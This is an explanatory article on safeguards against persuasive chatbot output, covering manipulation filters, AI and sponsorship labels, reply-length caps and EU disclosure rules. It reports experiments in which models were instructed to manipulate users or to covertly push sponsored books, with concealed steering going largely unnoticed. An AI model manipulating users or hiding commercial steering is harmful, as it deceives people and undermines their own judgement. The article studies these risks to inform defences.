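# Safeguards that stand between chatbot users and persuasive AI output

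## What counts as persuasion and where a safeguard can act

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude can change what people believe, what they buy and which causes they donate to. Each runs on a large language model, a program that has learned to produce text from very large amounts of it. A company that wants to limit the model's influence on users can train it differently, or leave it unchanged and alter the software around it. That software can label, shorten or rewrite replies, have a second model watch the conversation, or limit how long a user can chat. These protections are tooling-level safeguards, and their effect depends on the kind of influence they target and where they sit between the model and the user.

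### From the model to the screen

Suppose a user has £5,000 to put away for three years and asks the chatbot on a price-comparison website whether to choose a fixed-rate savings account or an investment fund. The website's software first adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users do not normally see. The website may use it to ask for a neutral comparison, or to ask the model to favour the fund because the website earns a commission on it. After the model writes its reply, a filter can check the text and block it, or a rewriter can replace it with a milder version. The interface determines whether the reply appears at once or slowly, whether it carries a label, and which product has the larger button. A separate monitor, usually another model, can read the whole exchange and warn the user or hand the conversation to a different model. Account rules apply before the user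 types anything, and set who may use the service, for how long and with which model. If none of these steps changes anything, the user has direct exposure, meaning that they see the reply as the model produced it.

The system prompt has a large effect on persuasion. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compares people who had no conversation with a model, people who had an ordinary political discussion with one, and people whose model was instructed to argue a side. Persuasion was higher with ordinary discussion than with no conversation, and rose sharply when the model had instructions to persuade. System prompts can also make a model less manipulative. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) suggests prompts that ask for an academic style or background facts, or that forbid named manipulative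 techniques. It considers this worth doing because it takes little effort, but fragile, with no principled reason to expect it to work robustly. The website that earns the commission also writes the system prompt, which creates a conflict of interest.

A filter or monitor can catch a bad reply whatever instructions the chatbot was given, but only if it can recognise the reply as bad. Interface and account rules often work without assessing the reply, so they can block good replies too. For example, a daily time limit can cut off a sound comparison of interest rates as well as a sales pitch.

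### Persuasion, rational persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion is communication that shapes a person's belief or action without force. Some writers also count threats, and others count only reasoned argument. El-Sayed and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google DeepMind, take a position in between and divide persuasion into rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion gives the person relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence to weigh, as when a chatbot correctly points out that a fund lost money in two of the last ten years. Manipulation misrepresents information or exploits cognitive biases (predictable errors that come from mental shortcuts) in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. It includes deception, which plants false beliefs, as when a chatbot falsely claims that an offer closes tonight.

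El-Sayed and colleagues argue that manipulation harms a person even when the decision turns out well, because it bypasses the person's own judgement. They call this process harm and distinguish it from outcome harm, which follows from the decision itself. Rational persuasion can also lead to outcome harm. For example, someone may have excellent reasons to give a child a nutritious meal and no way of knowing that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients. Outcomes also vary between users. Advice to count calories can help one person and endanger another who is already underweight. El-Sayed and colleagues therefore aim their safeguards at the process.

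Their method is to find the mechanism through which a reply influences someone and match the mitigation to it. They rank six mechanisms by risk of process harm. Deception and manipulative strategies, such as fearmongering or gaslighting (making people doubt their own perception), carry the highest risk. Human-like presentation, building trust and rapport, and changing the choice environment, for instance with a pre-selected option, rank in the middle. Personalisation ranks lowest because an argument that fits the user's circumstances can still be a good argument. For example, a saver who may need the money next year ought to hear about withdrawal penalties.

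A classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, is well suited to catching fearmongering. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, has built classifiers for fearmongering, scapegoating and alienation, and El-Sayed and colleagues propose that developers use such tools to filter model replies, much as websites already filter toxic comments. A pre-selected option requires a change to the interface, because a text classifier can't detect it. El-Sayed and colleagues say that their ranking is not an exact science, and they tested none of the mitigations. They also acknowledge that the line between the two kinds of persuasion is hard to maintain in practice. For example, a fitness coach might cite good medical evidence for exercise and shame the client's body in the same conversation. A filter that blocks the whole message would remove the evidence as well as the shaming.

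### How experiments measure persuasion

Most experiments on persuasive chatbots share a design. Participants rate their agreement with a statement, often from 0 to 100, then talk to a chatbot and rate the statement again. A control group gives ratings without the persuasive conversation, because answers can drift for other reasons. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three large experiments of this kind with 76,977 UK adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. They calculate the persuasive effect as follows:

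effect = average final rating in the chatbot group − average final rating in the control group

If the two averages are 60 and 50, the effect is 10 percentage points (pp). This could mean that everyone moved by ten points, or that one person in five moved by fifty and the rest didn't move. In other studies the unit refers to a share of people. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) found that a conversation with a chatbot raised support for letting undocumented immigrants pay the lower college fees that US states charge their residents by about 13 pp, compared with a control group that watched an unrelated video. Percentage points differ from percentages. In the experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues, a prompt that asked the model for facts and evidence had an effect of 10.60 pp, and a basic prompt to be as persuasive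 as possible had an effect of 8.34 pp. The first prompt was therefore 2.26 pp, or 27%, more persuasive.

To test a safeguard, researchers need a further group that talks to the same chatbot with the safeguard in place. If the conversation moves people by 10 percentage points without a label and by 8 with one, the label has removed a fifth of the persuasion. Without the control group, researchers would still see the 2-point gap, but they could not tell whether it was a fifth of the effect or nearly all of it.

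Ratings taken straight after a chat overstate the lasting change. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, a little over half of the effect remained after five weeks. Asking people how persuasive a message seemed doesn't help, because perceived persuasiveness rarely correlates with the actual effect, as Chen and colleagues point out. A safeguard that makes replies feel less pushy may therefore not make them less persuasive. To measure persuasion, some researchers also give participants a choice with money at stake.

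### How often a model manipulates and how well it works

In March 2026, Google DeepMind published a study of this kind, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026). It reports nine experiments on public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. About a third of the participants read arguments on flip cards, and the rest talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges. In all the chatbot conversations, the system prompt gave the model a hidden goal. For half of the chatbot users, it also told the model to use particular manipulative techniques, and for the other half, it told the model not to deceive or invent misinformation. Participants gave ratings from 0 to 100 before and after, and then chose, for example, whether to sign a petition, donate part of their bonus or invest it.

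The study measures propensity and efficacy separately. Propensity is how often the model uses manipulative cues, and efficacy is how often participants change their beliefs or act in line with the model's goal. To measure propensity, the study used a second language model to search the public-policy replies for eight cues, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. This second model found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies from the model instructed to manipulate and in 8.8% of replies from the model given only a hidden goal.

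Akbulut and colleagues report efficacy as an odds ratio. In the finance experiments, among people who at first preferred the other fund, 327 switched and 175 did not (65% switched) after talking to a model instructed to manipulate. In the flip-card group, 153 switched and 282 did not (35% switched). The odds ratio is (327 ÷ 175) ÷ (153 ÷ 282), or 3.44. A value of 1 would mean that the chatbot was no more effective than the cards.

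| Outcome, compared with flip cards | Instructions to manipulate | Hidden goal only |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy: switched sides | 2.10 | 1.83 |
| Public policy: donated | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Finance: switched funds | 3.44 | 3.05 |
| Finance: invested the bonus | 1.52 | 1.38 |
| Health: switched supplements | 1.42 | 0.79 |
| Health: paid for a trial | 1.16 | 1.02 |

The ratios for donations and supplement trials, and the 0.79, are statistically compatible with no effect. The closeness of the two columns is more striking. Akbulut and colleagues compared the two chatbot groups on twelve outcomes and found a significant difference on three, all changes of belief in finance or health. In public policy, the only subject where they counted cues, one group received more than three times as many manipulative replies as the other, but no outcome differed significantly. Appeals to fear and guilt were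 correlated with less change of belief, but this may be because such appeals were more common in conversations with stubborn participants.

The study cannot isolate the effect of manipulation because its measure of efficacy counts every change of mind, including those that good arguments produced. The flip cards were also one-sided, so the ratios show what a conversation adds to one-sided reading. The health cards imitated reviews from a focus group and were unusually persuasive, which may partly explain the chatbot's weak results on that topic. In DeepMind's own summary of the work, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) cautions that behaviour in a controlled setting does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it.

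### What a filter for manipulation removes

A company that filters out manipulative replies spares its users a process harm, and that may be reason enough to do it. But the DeepMind results give little reason to expect that users will then change their minds much less often. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the prompt asking for facts and evidence was the most persuasive, ahead of prompts for storytelling and other psychological techniques. A filter for manipulation would let much of that influence through, and a filter broad enough to stop it would remove arguments that users have good reason to want. Fact-filled replies can also be manipulative, however. The methods that raised persuasion in these experiments also lowered factual accuracy, so some of the fact-filled replies misrepresented the facts and were manipulative under El-Sayed and colleagues' definition. Catching those replies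 takes a fact-checker, since their tone may be calm.

Filters also produce false positives, in which a harmless reply triggers a warning or restriction. One of DeepMind's flip cards warned that a slow-growing fund might not keep up with inflation. Such a warning is fearmongering only if it exaggerates the risk, which can't be judged from the sentence alone. When Akbulut and colleagues checked their AI judge on clear examples, 93% of its flags were correct. On difficult replies, where ordinary raters decided what was correct, the figure fell to 70%. Experts who labelled a small sample agreed only weakly with the judge (0.15 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) and no better than chance with the ordinary raters (−0.046). Because experts and ordinary raters disagree about what counts as manipulation in hard cases, the number of false positives is also in dispute.

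Manipulative replies can also be so rare that most of a filter's flags are false positives. When Akbulut and colleagues simulated conversations in which the model was instructed to help the user decide, the judge found cues in only 1.9% of replies. At that rate, 19 of every 1,000 replies would be manipulative. If a filter caught 94% of those, as the judge did on clear examples, and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest, a rate assumed here for illustration, it would flag 18 replies correctly and 49 wrongly. Nearly three in four flags would be false positives.

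### Reading less, or being moved less by each reading

A safeguard can reduce influence without assessing any reply, because total influence depends on both how much people read and how much each reading affects them. Chen and colleagues take this point from political science, where a voter must receive a message before accepting it. Total influence is roughly the number of people reached multiplied by the average effect on each, so a chatbot that moves 1,000 people by 10 percentage points has the same total influence as one that moves 2,000 people by 5.

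In experiments by Chen and colleagues, chatbots were about as persuasive as campaign videos once people engaged with them, although other studies have found models more persuasive than paid human persuaders. Outside the laboratory, a campaign must first pay for voters' attention. Chen and colleagues estimated that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with traditional methods. They still concluded in May 2025 that chatbots were not a substantial threat to democracy, because campaigns could not easily get enough voters to talk to a chatbot, but they expected the risk to grow as chatbot use increased.

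The saver on the comparison website presents no such obstacle, because that user opened the conversation and wants an answer. Exposure therefore depends on the length of the reply, how long the chat goes on and whether the model answers at all. A time limit limits exposure, whereas a warning leaves the text in place and is meant to weaken its effect.

Either approach can deprive the user of information. The saver may never learn about the withdrawal penalty if a filter blocks the reply or if the shorter version drops the fourth paragraph, where the penalty was mentioned. Users also lose choice when they cannot continue the conversation, keep the same model or turn the safeguard off. El-Sayed and colleagues want users to be able to say how much influence they accept, and they note that many people seek out persuasion, for instance from weight-management and coaching services. Limiting users'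 choices for their own good is paternalism, even when the limit works. If a saver asks a chatbot to talk her out of an impulsive investment, a safeguard that she cannot switch off may deny her the persuasion she asked for.

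## Labels and warnings on persuasive messages

A label adds a fact about a chatbot's reply without changing the reply. The saver on the price-comparison website would read the same comparison of the savings account and the fund, with a short notice above it. A source label states that an AI wrote the text, and a sponsorship label states that the website earns a commission on the fund. A notice can also warn that a particular reply invents a deadline, but then software has to judge the reply and will sometimes be wrong (the section on a browser tool that flags manipulative replies covers such warnings). Source and sponsorship labels need no such judgement, because the company already knows that its chatbot is an AI and who pays for its recommendations.

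Labels that identify a message as coming from a machine or a seller protect readers against persuasion only if readers then lose some trust in the message. In the main experiments so far, most readers did not trust the message less, or their trust fell too little for the researchers to detect.

### Telling readers that an AI wrote the message

In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans a short text supporting one of four policies, on geoengineering, drug importation, pay for college athletes or the liability of social media platforms. They chose subjects on which few people hold firm views so that the texts had a fair chance of persuading readers. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote all four texts in June 2024, and the researchers edited them only to correct factual errors (Gallegos et al., 2025 preprint).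 Some participants were told that an expert AI model trained in US policy had written the text, some that a human policy expert had written it, and the rest were told nothing about the author. The researchers assigned participants to these three groups at random and used the same texts in each.

On a 0–100 scale, support for the policy rose by an average of 9.74 percentage points after participants read the message. Every group read a message, so some of that rise may have happened without one, but this doesn't affect the comparison between labels. Most participants believed the label they saw (94.6% of those with the AI label, 89.3% of those with the human label, and 92.0% across both groups).

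Even so, the AI label made almost no difference. People who saw it moved 0.11 points more than people who saw no label, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well) from −1.73 to 1.96. They moved 1.04 points less than people who saw the human label (−2.89 to 0.80). Neither difference is statistically significant, and the labels didn't significantly change how accurate people thought the text was or whether they would share it.

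The comparison with no label matters most for a labelling law, because under most proposals human-written text would carry no notice. The interval for that comparison includes a small effect. At its lower end, the label would have removed 1.73 of the 9.74 points, or about 18% of the shift. A reduction of half is hard to reconcile with the data.

The AI label may put people off slightly compared with a human expert label. When Gallegos and colleagues excluded participants who had not believed their label, the gap between the AI and human labels grew to 1.82 points, just short of statistical significance, while the gap between the AI label and no label stayed near zero. Older participants also reacted less favourably to the AI label than to the human one, by an estimated 3.13 points. Age was the only one of the five characteristics the researchers examined that made a difference, so this result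 needs repeating before anyone designs a label around it.

The label in this experiment flatteringly described the model as an expert, and a notice that AI often makes mistakes might have worked differently. The experiment also used single texts whose author readers could not easily guess. Without a label, 39% thought a human had written the text, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure. Someone who opens ChatGPT already knows that an AI writes the replies, so a source label gives them even less new information. Gallegos and colleagues point out that studies of conversations have also found no significant difference between labelling conditions.

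Source labels reduce influence in some settings. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review of medical research, describes two examples. Ji and Zhang found that an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, though strong arguments partly made up for it. Ballot and colleagues had 554 people discuss COVID-19 conspiracy theories with a language model, and belief in the theories fell further among those who thought they were talking to a human. In both cases the AI was arguing against a falsehood, so distrust of the AI helped the false belief persist. A source label can't prevent this because it is the same on good and bad arguments.

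Labels have a clearer effect on images. In two experiments, *Labeling AI-generated media online* found that labeling a post with an AI-generated image reduced belief in the claim the image implied by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers are spread), compared with no label. One likely reason is that a picture of a flood stops being evidence of the flood once viewers know that software made it, while an argument for importing cheaper medicines is equally good or bad whoever wrote it. For online content more generally, *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) found that labels made content seem less accurate but had limited other effects.

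### Telling shoppers that the chatbot is promoting a product

A saver has more reason to care whether an adviser earns a commission than whether the adviser is an AI. An AI with no stake in the decision may give excellent advice, whereas an adviser who earns money from one of the options has a motive to recommend it. A sponsorship label reveals that motive, so one might expect it to affect the saver's judgment more than a label saying that the advice came from an AI.

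Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested this with 2,012 people in the US who regularly read ebooks. Each participant chose one book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles and expected to receive it. Software picked a fifth of the books at random to treat as sponsored, so people choosing without any influence would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Random selection also meant that the sponsored books were no better than the others on average.

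One group used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top of the results. The other four groups talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five models (OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, or the Chinese models Qwen3 235b and DeepSeek v3.2). In the neutral version, the chatbot showed sponsored books first but used their original descriptions. In the active version, it had instructions to persuade the user to choose a sponsored book. In the third version, the chatbot had the same instructions, but users saw a warning before the task that it would promote some products, and a "Sponsored" label beside each of those products. In the last version, the chatbot had instructions to persuade users without letting them notice.

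| Group | Chose a sponsored book | Reported any bias | Detection accuracy | Change in keeping the book after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% | −1.2 pp |
| Neutral chat placement | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% | −3.2 pp |
| Active persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% | −5.2 pp |
| Persuasion with label and warning | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% | −5.0 pp |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% | −5.2 pp |

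Presenting sponsored books neutrally in a chat raised the share of participants who chose one by 4.4 percentage points over search, which is not a significant difference. Instructing the models to persuade added another 34.4 points, and the five models did not differ significantly from one another. With both the label and the warning, more than half of the participants still chose a sponsored book. Before the experiment, Salvi and colleagues predicted that disclosure would reduce persuasion, but the results did not confirm this.

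Salvi and colleagues asked participants whether they had noticed any bias or promotion and, if so, which books the system had favoured. Detection accuracy is the share of the named books that really were sponsored, with a score of zero for anyone who had noticed nothing. The label doubled this score, but only to 35.1%. That figure probably understates how many people saw the label, since a participant who reads "Sponsored" beside a book may consider the promotion open and honest, and so report no bias. Among those in the labelled group who did report bias, 87.3% of the books they named were sponsored. The researchers suspect that many others saw the label without connecting it to the chatbot's advice.

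Participants could then keep their book or take a dollar instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between groups, so people who had followed the chatbot's advice valued their choice about as much as people who had used the search page. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the same choice again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in all three persuasion groups. In the labelled group it fell from 38.8% to 33.8%, although these participants had known about the promotion all along. Salvi and colleagues conclude that people learned something from the debriefing that they had not learned from the label. However, the debriefing also described the experiment as a study of AI manipulation, which may have made some people less willing to keep their book.

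Participants received the price of their book in cash because the researchers could not deliver the ebooks. The researchers discovered this only after collecting the data, so it can't have affected anyone's choice. A bigger difference from ordinary shopping is that the book was free. People who spend £5,000 of their own money may read a label more carefully than people who pick a free novel. Real advertising may also be harder to resist, because the software chose sponsored books at random, whereas an advertiser would match them to the customer. In a smaller experiment with 179 people, the chatbot chose what to advertise from what each user had revealed in the conversation. Its researchers describe the experiment in AIhub's *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (2026).

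### What a drop of 5.7 points can show

With the label and warning, the share of participants who chose a sponsored book fell from 61.2% to 55.5%, a drop of 5.7 percentage points that is not statistically significant. The standard error of the difference is just under 3.5 points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly −12.5 to +1.1 points. The data are therefore compatible with no effect, but also with the label keeping one in eight participants from choosing a sponsored book. Salvi and colleagues report a wider interval, from −15.2 to +3.8 points, because they made ten comparisons between groups and adjusted for the higher chance of a false positive.

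With about 400 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect differences of around 10 percentage points. An 80% chance of detecting a true drop of 5.7 points would have required about 1,200 people per group. Salvi and colleagues also ran the unlabelled persuasion group in January 2026 and the labelled group in February, so they did not randomly assign people between the two. The labelled group received both a warning and labels, so nobody can tell which of them produced the drop, if either did.

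The instructions to persuade raised the choice of sponsored books by 34.4 pp over neutral chat. The label's 5.7 pp reduction is about a sixth of that increase. Even the largest reduction within the interval, 12.5 pp, would be a little over a third of it, leaving most of the chatbot's influence in place.

### Steering that the label does not mark

Salvi and colleagues found a possible explanation in the transcripts. They had three language models check the book descriptions for eleven persuasive techniques, and they counted a technique only when all three models found it. In the active persuasion group, the chatbots used gushing language more often for sponsored books than for other books (by 96 percentage points) and more often linked them to the user's tastes (by 65 points). Descriptions of sponsored books were also 67 words longer on average. The chatbots gave caveats and discouraging remarks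 more often for books without a sponsor (by 55 points). Outright false claims were rare.

Users were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot had expressed doubts about the other books or described them perfunctorily. This is a correlation, since the models adapted their techniques to each conversation and some users may have been easier to steer. But if those descriptions did influence users' choices, the label was in the wrong place, because it marked the sponsored book while much of the steering was in the descriptions of the others. A saver who sees "Sponsored" beside the fund still doesn't know that the chatbot listed every drawback of the savings account and left out its main advantage.

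The label did not make the chatbots any more restrained, either. They used almost the same techniques with the label as without it, except that they sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. They were more restrained when they concealed the promotion. They wrote fuller descriptions of the other books and appealed less to the user's tastes, and the share of people who chose a sponsored book fell to 40.7%. An advertiser who hides the promotion would give up some sales, but customers would be unlikely to notice, since only 14.6% of the concealed group reported any bias. That share is statistically indistinguishable from the share in the groups where the chatbot or search page did no persuading.

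A company could reduce sponsored choices much more by changing its chatbot's instructions than by adding a label. The neutral chatbot still put sponsored books first, but 26.8% of people chose one, compared with 61.2% with active persuasion. That gap is six times the drop under the label. Salvi and colleagues therefore suggest that regulators consider separating recommendations from commercial goals, having independent auditors inspect system prompts, and limiting the techniques that shopping chatbots may use.

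### What disclosure law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, makes a source notice compulsory for many chatbots. Providers must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious from the context, according to Lexology's *European Commission Publishes Final Guidelines on AI Transparency Obligations*. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard adds that the notice is due at the first interaction and that fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, with lower limits for small and medium-sized firms.

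In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act and moved several of its deadlines, but not the one for informing chatbot users. It extended the deadline for a separate duty in Article 50(2), which requires providers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that providers of systems already on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to comply. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, confirms that this extension did not cover systems that interact directly with people. The marks must be machine-readable, so they help software recognise AI output but need not include text that readers can see.

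The exception for obvious cases probably covers most people who open ChatGPT on purpose. The duty matters more for a customer-service chatbot with a human name and photograph, which users could easily mistake for a person. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) give companies and authorities practical advice on applying the rules but are not legally binding (Ravia and Hammer, *European Commission Publishes Final Guidelines on AI Transparency Obligations*, 2026).

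A notice that satisfies this duty need not mention a commission. Any requirement to disclose one would come from advertising and consumer law. Salvi and colleagues cite the EU's Digital Services Act and Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, and a 2015 US Federal Trade Commission policy statement on deceptively formatted advertisements. They describe the norms for advertising inside chatbots as still emerging. The AI Act also bans some manipulative techniques outright, rather than requiring their disclosure. In the US, two federal bills of 2023 would have required labels on AI content, but Congress passed neither, according to Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness*.

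### The right to know

The EU's disclosure rules are meant to help people recognise AI and so reduce the risk of deception and manipulation, according to SCL's *European Commission publishes guidelines on AI transparency obligations* (2026). In experiments, labels did help people recognise AI. In the study by Gallegos and colleagues, 94.6% of people who saw a label realised that an AI had written the text, compared with only 31% of those who saw no label. If people are entitled to know whether a person or a machine is addressing them, the label met that entitlement even though it did not change their opinions.

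The argument is even stronger for sponsorship. A website that presents paid promotion as impartial advice creates a false belief, which is deception under El-Sayed and colleagues' definition even if the fund it promotes suits the saver. Once she learns about the commission from a label, she can ask the chatbot what it left out or compare the same products on another site. She may also look into the fund and choose it anyway. That choice would be counted as a failure of the label in an experiment, even though she knew about the commission when she made it.

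This defence doesn't fully apply to the bookshop experiment. The sponsored books were selected at random, so informed shoppers had no reason to choose one more than about 20% of the time, but 55.5% of them did. Most of those people were steered, whether or not they knew it. But they kept their books as often as anyone else, so it isn't clear that the steering left them with books they didn't want.

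Labels take only a moment to read and remove no information or choice, so they are easier to justify than safeguards that block replies or end conversations. But a company may mistake a label for all the protection its users need. In their preprint, Gallegos and colleagues argue that reducing persuasion should not be the main reason for a labelling policy, and the bookshop results support their argument.

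A duty to disclose also gives regulators a rule to enforce against companies that hide their promotions. Regulators could not rely on customer complaints to find these companies, because few people in the concealed group noticed anything. They would need to see the instructions each company gave its model.

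## Limiting the length and speed of replies

A cap on length or speed changes how much text reaches the user and how quickly, which a label does not. The price-comparison website could limit its chatbot to three or four sentences per reply, or make the saver wait 90 seconds for each answer. Either cap would apply to both honest and dishonest replies.

The most direct evidence on such caps comes from a study with a different purpose. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with skilled human persuaders, then shortened and slowed the models' replies to find out why the models were more persuasive.

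### AI against debaters and canvassers

The research consists of four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants, run between October 2025 and May 2026. The researchers preregistered all four, publishing their plans before collecting any data. In the first three, each conversation was about one of ten UK policies, such as raising the state pension age or returning the Parthenon Marbles. Participants rated the policy before and after exchanging two to ten turns of messages with a partner. Nobody told them whether the partner was a human or an AI. The control group chatted with an AI about a neutral, non-political topic, so time spent typing to a chatbot can't explain the difference between the groups.

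The 295 human persuaders included ordinary people recruited online and world championship debaters. Some of the ordinary people had qualified by winning a four-round persuasion tournament. The debaters had about an hour and a half of live practice and could win cash bonuses of £1,000. After losing to the AI, they received a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI, review their past results and see what the AI would have written at key moments. The last group was 19 professional canvassers from a UK firm, who earned £140 an hour and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations.

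The AI models, which included versions of Claude, GPT, Grok and Gemini, had instructions to persuade by providing information. In the first two experiments, they moved participants about 14 percentage points further than the control conversation did, and were more persuasive than every group of humans. The canvassers moved people by 6.9 points, 5.9 fewer than the AI. The human with the highest estimated effect, a coached debater, was 4.0 points behind the AI. The AI was also more persuasive than the humans on all ten policies, by 3.0 to 9.6 points.

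In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Some had first talked to Claude Opus 4.6 and others to one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised an extra 6.4 pence per person and the AI an extra 17.2 pence. More people gave after talking to the AI, and those who gave donated more.

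The chat software put the human persuaders at some disadvantage. It blocked copying and pasting and stopped them from typing while they waited for their partner's reply, so they had to compose every message on the spot. A salesperson with prepared answers would be faster. This disadvantage affects only the comparison between the AI and humans. The value of a reply cap as a consumer safeguard depends on how much less persuasive it makes the AI, which the second experiment measured.

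### The effect of shorter, slower replies

Without limits, the AI wrote an average of 294 words per message and produced them in under a second. For one group in the second experiment, the researchers limited the AI to the length and speed of the debaters' messages, which had averaged 51 words and 92 seconds. The limited AI wrote about 55 words per message after a wait of about 92 seconds. Its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points from roughly 14, or about 30%, and it was no longer more persuasive than the coached debaters.

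This reduction is larger and clearer than those from source or sponsorship labels. The comparison is rough because the bookshop experiment counted choices, while the others measured opinions. The capped AI still moved people's opinions by almost 10 points, more than the canvassers did.

It was also surprisingly hard to make the models brief. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked for messages of a certain length, some models regularly wrote too much and others too little. The researchers therefore gave up on controlling each message and steered the average, setting a new target every day:

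next target = (desired average − share of data collected × average so far) ÷ share still to collect

Suppose the desired average is 51 words, and the model has averaged 61 words over the first half of the experiment. The next target is (51 − 0.5 × 61) ÷ 0.5, or 41 words, so that shorter messages in the second half offset the longer ones in the first. This works for an experiment, where only the average matters, but it doesn't protect a user who receives a 120-word sales pitch, even if someone else receives a 20-word message the next day. A company that wanted a dependable limit would need software to check each reply and send long ones back for shortening, since cutting the text off could remove a warning or the end of a sentence.

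### Why the number of claims matters

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI wins because it can fit more facts into a conversation. They measured claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation. "This fund lost money in two of the last ten years" is such a claim, while "you deserve a better return" is not. Software extracted the claims from every message and checked them against the web. The unconstrained AI made about 37 claims per conversation and the constrained AI about 12.

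Across the groups of humans and AI models, the average number of claims closely tracked the average persuasive effect, accounting for 89% of the variation between groups (R² = 0.89). After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers could no longer detect a difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans. The 89% applies to group averages, so it does not mean that counting claims would predict 89% of the variation in how far individual people change their minds.

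The count of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the count of all claims, with an R² of 0.75. False claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones, so leaving them out misses part of what persuaded people. They were also just as strongly associated with participants' feeling that they had learned a lot. Readers evidently could not screen out the errors themselves, which is an argument for some kind of protection. But a length cap removes true claims along with false ones. If a tenth of the claims are false, cutting 37 claims to 12 removes two or three false claims and more than twenty true ones.

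Participants' ratings of their partner also suggest that the constraint mainly removed information. Ratings of argument strength and of how much people had learned each fell by about 11.8 points, while enjoyment and the feeling of being understood fell by little more than half as much. Participants rated the constrained AI as seeming 7.5 points more human, presumably because the unconstrained AI wrote 294 words in under a second, much faster than people write. This is a drawback for a safeguard, since El-Sayed and colleagues list human-like presentation among the mechanisms through which a chatbot can manipulate people.

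The constraint cut the words in each message by 81% and the number of claims by 68%, but it reduced the persuasive effect by only 30%. The shorter messages contained more claims for their length. Assuming both versions of the AI sent six messages, the normal one made about 2.1 claims per 100 words and the constrained one about 3.6.

Each further claim also seems to add less than the one before. Hackenburg and colleagues plotted claims on a logarithmic scale, on which every halving counts as an equal step. If the loss of claims caused the whole 4.2-point drop, each halving reduces the AI's persuasive effect by about 2.6 points. A milder cap that halved the claims from 37 to 18 or 19 would then leave more than 80% of the effect. To halve the effect, a company would have to allow fewer than six claims in the whole conversation. These projections assume that the claim-density account is right,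 but nobody assigned claim counts at random. Longer messages contain more examples and repetition as well as more facts, and any of these could explain part of the effect.

Even if the account is right, a fixed word limit may become less effective as models change. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a study of disclosing a chatbot's intent to persuade, counted 2.01 claims per message, compared with 0.70 in the 2025 experiments from which it took its persuasion prompt. The most likely reason is that it used a newer model, although it did not test this directly. A 100-word limit set for one model could allow considerably more claims from its successor.

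### Separating length from delay

The constrained AI's replies were both short and slow, so the experiment can't show which of the two made it less persuasive. An experiment with separate groups for normal, short, slow, and both short and slow replies would settle the question. If short replies alone produced the full reduction, users wouldn't need to wait longer for them. Other studies have varied one feature at a time, but none fully substitutes for that experiment.

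The evidence on length mostly concerns how much information a reply contains. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) had 304 people in the US rate factual claims and opinions from 0 to 100 before and after reading a single AI reply. The less detailed replies contained one key fact, one citation and at most one statistic, while the detailed ones contained at least two of each. Detailed replies moved people an estimated 3.72 points further towards the AI's position, and the odds of changing sides were about 2.4 times as high. This supports the idea that replies with more claims are more persuasive, and it does so with random assignment, whereas the earlier evidence was a correlation. The study does not isolate the effect of length, because citations can make a reply more credible as well as longer.

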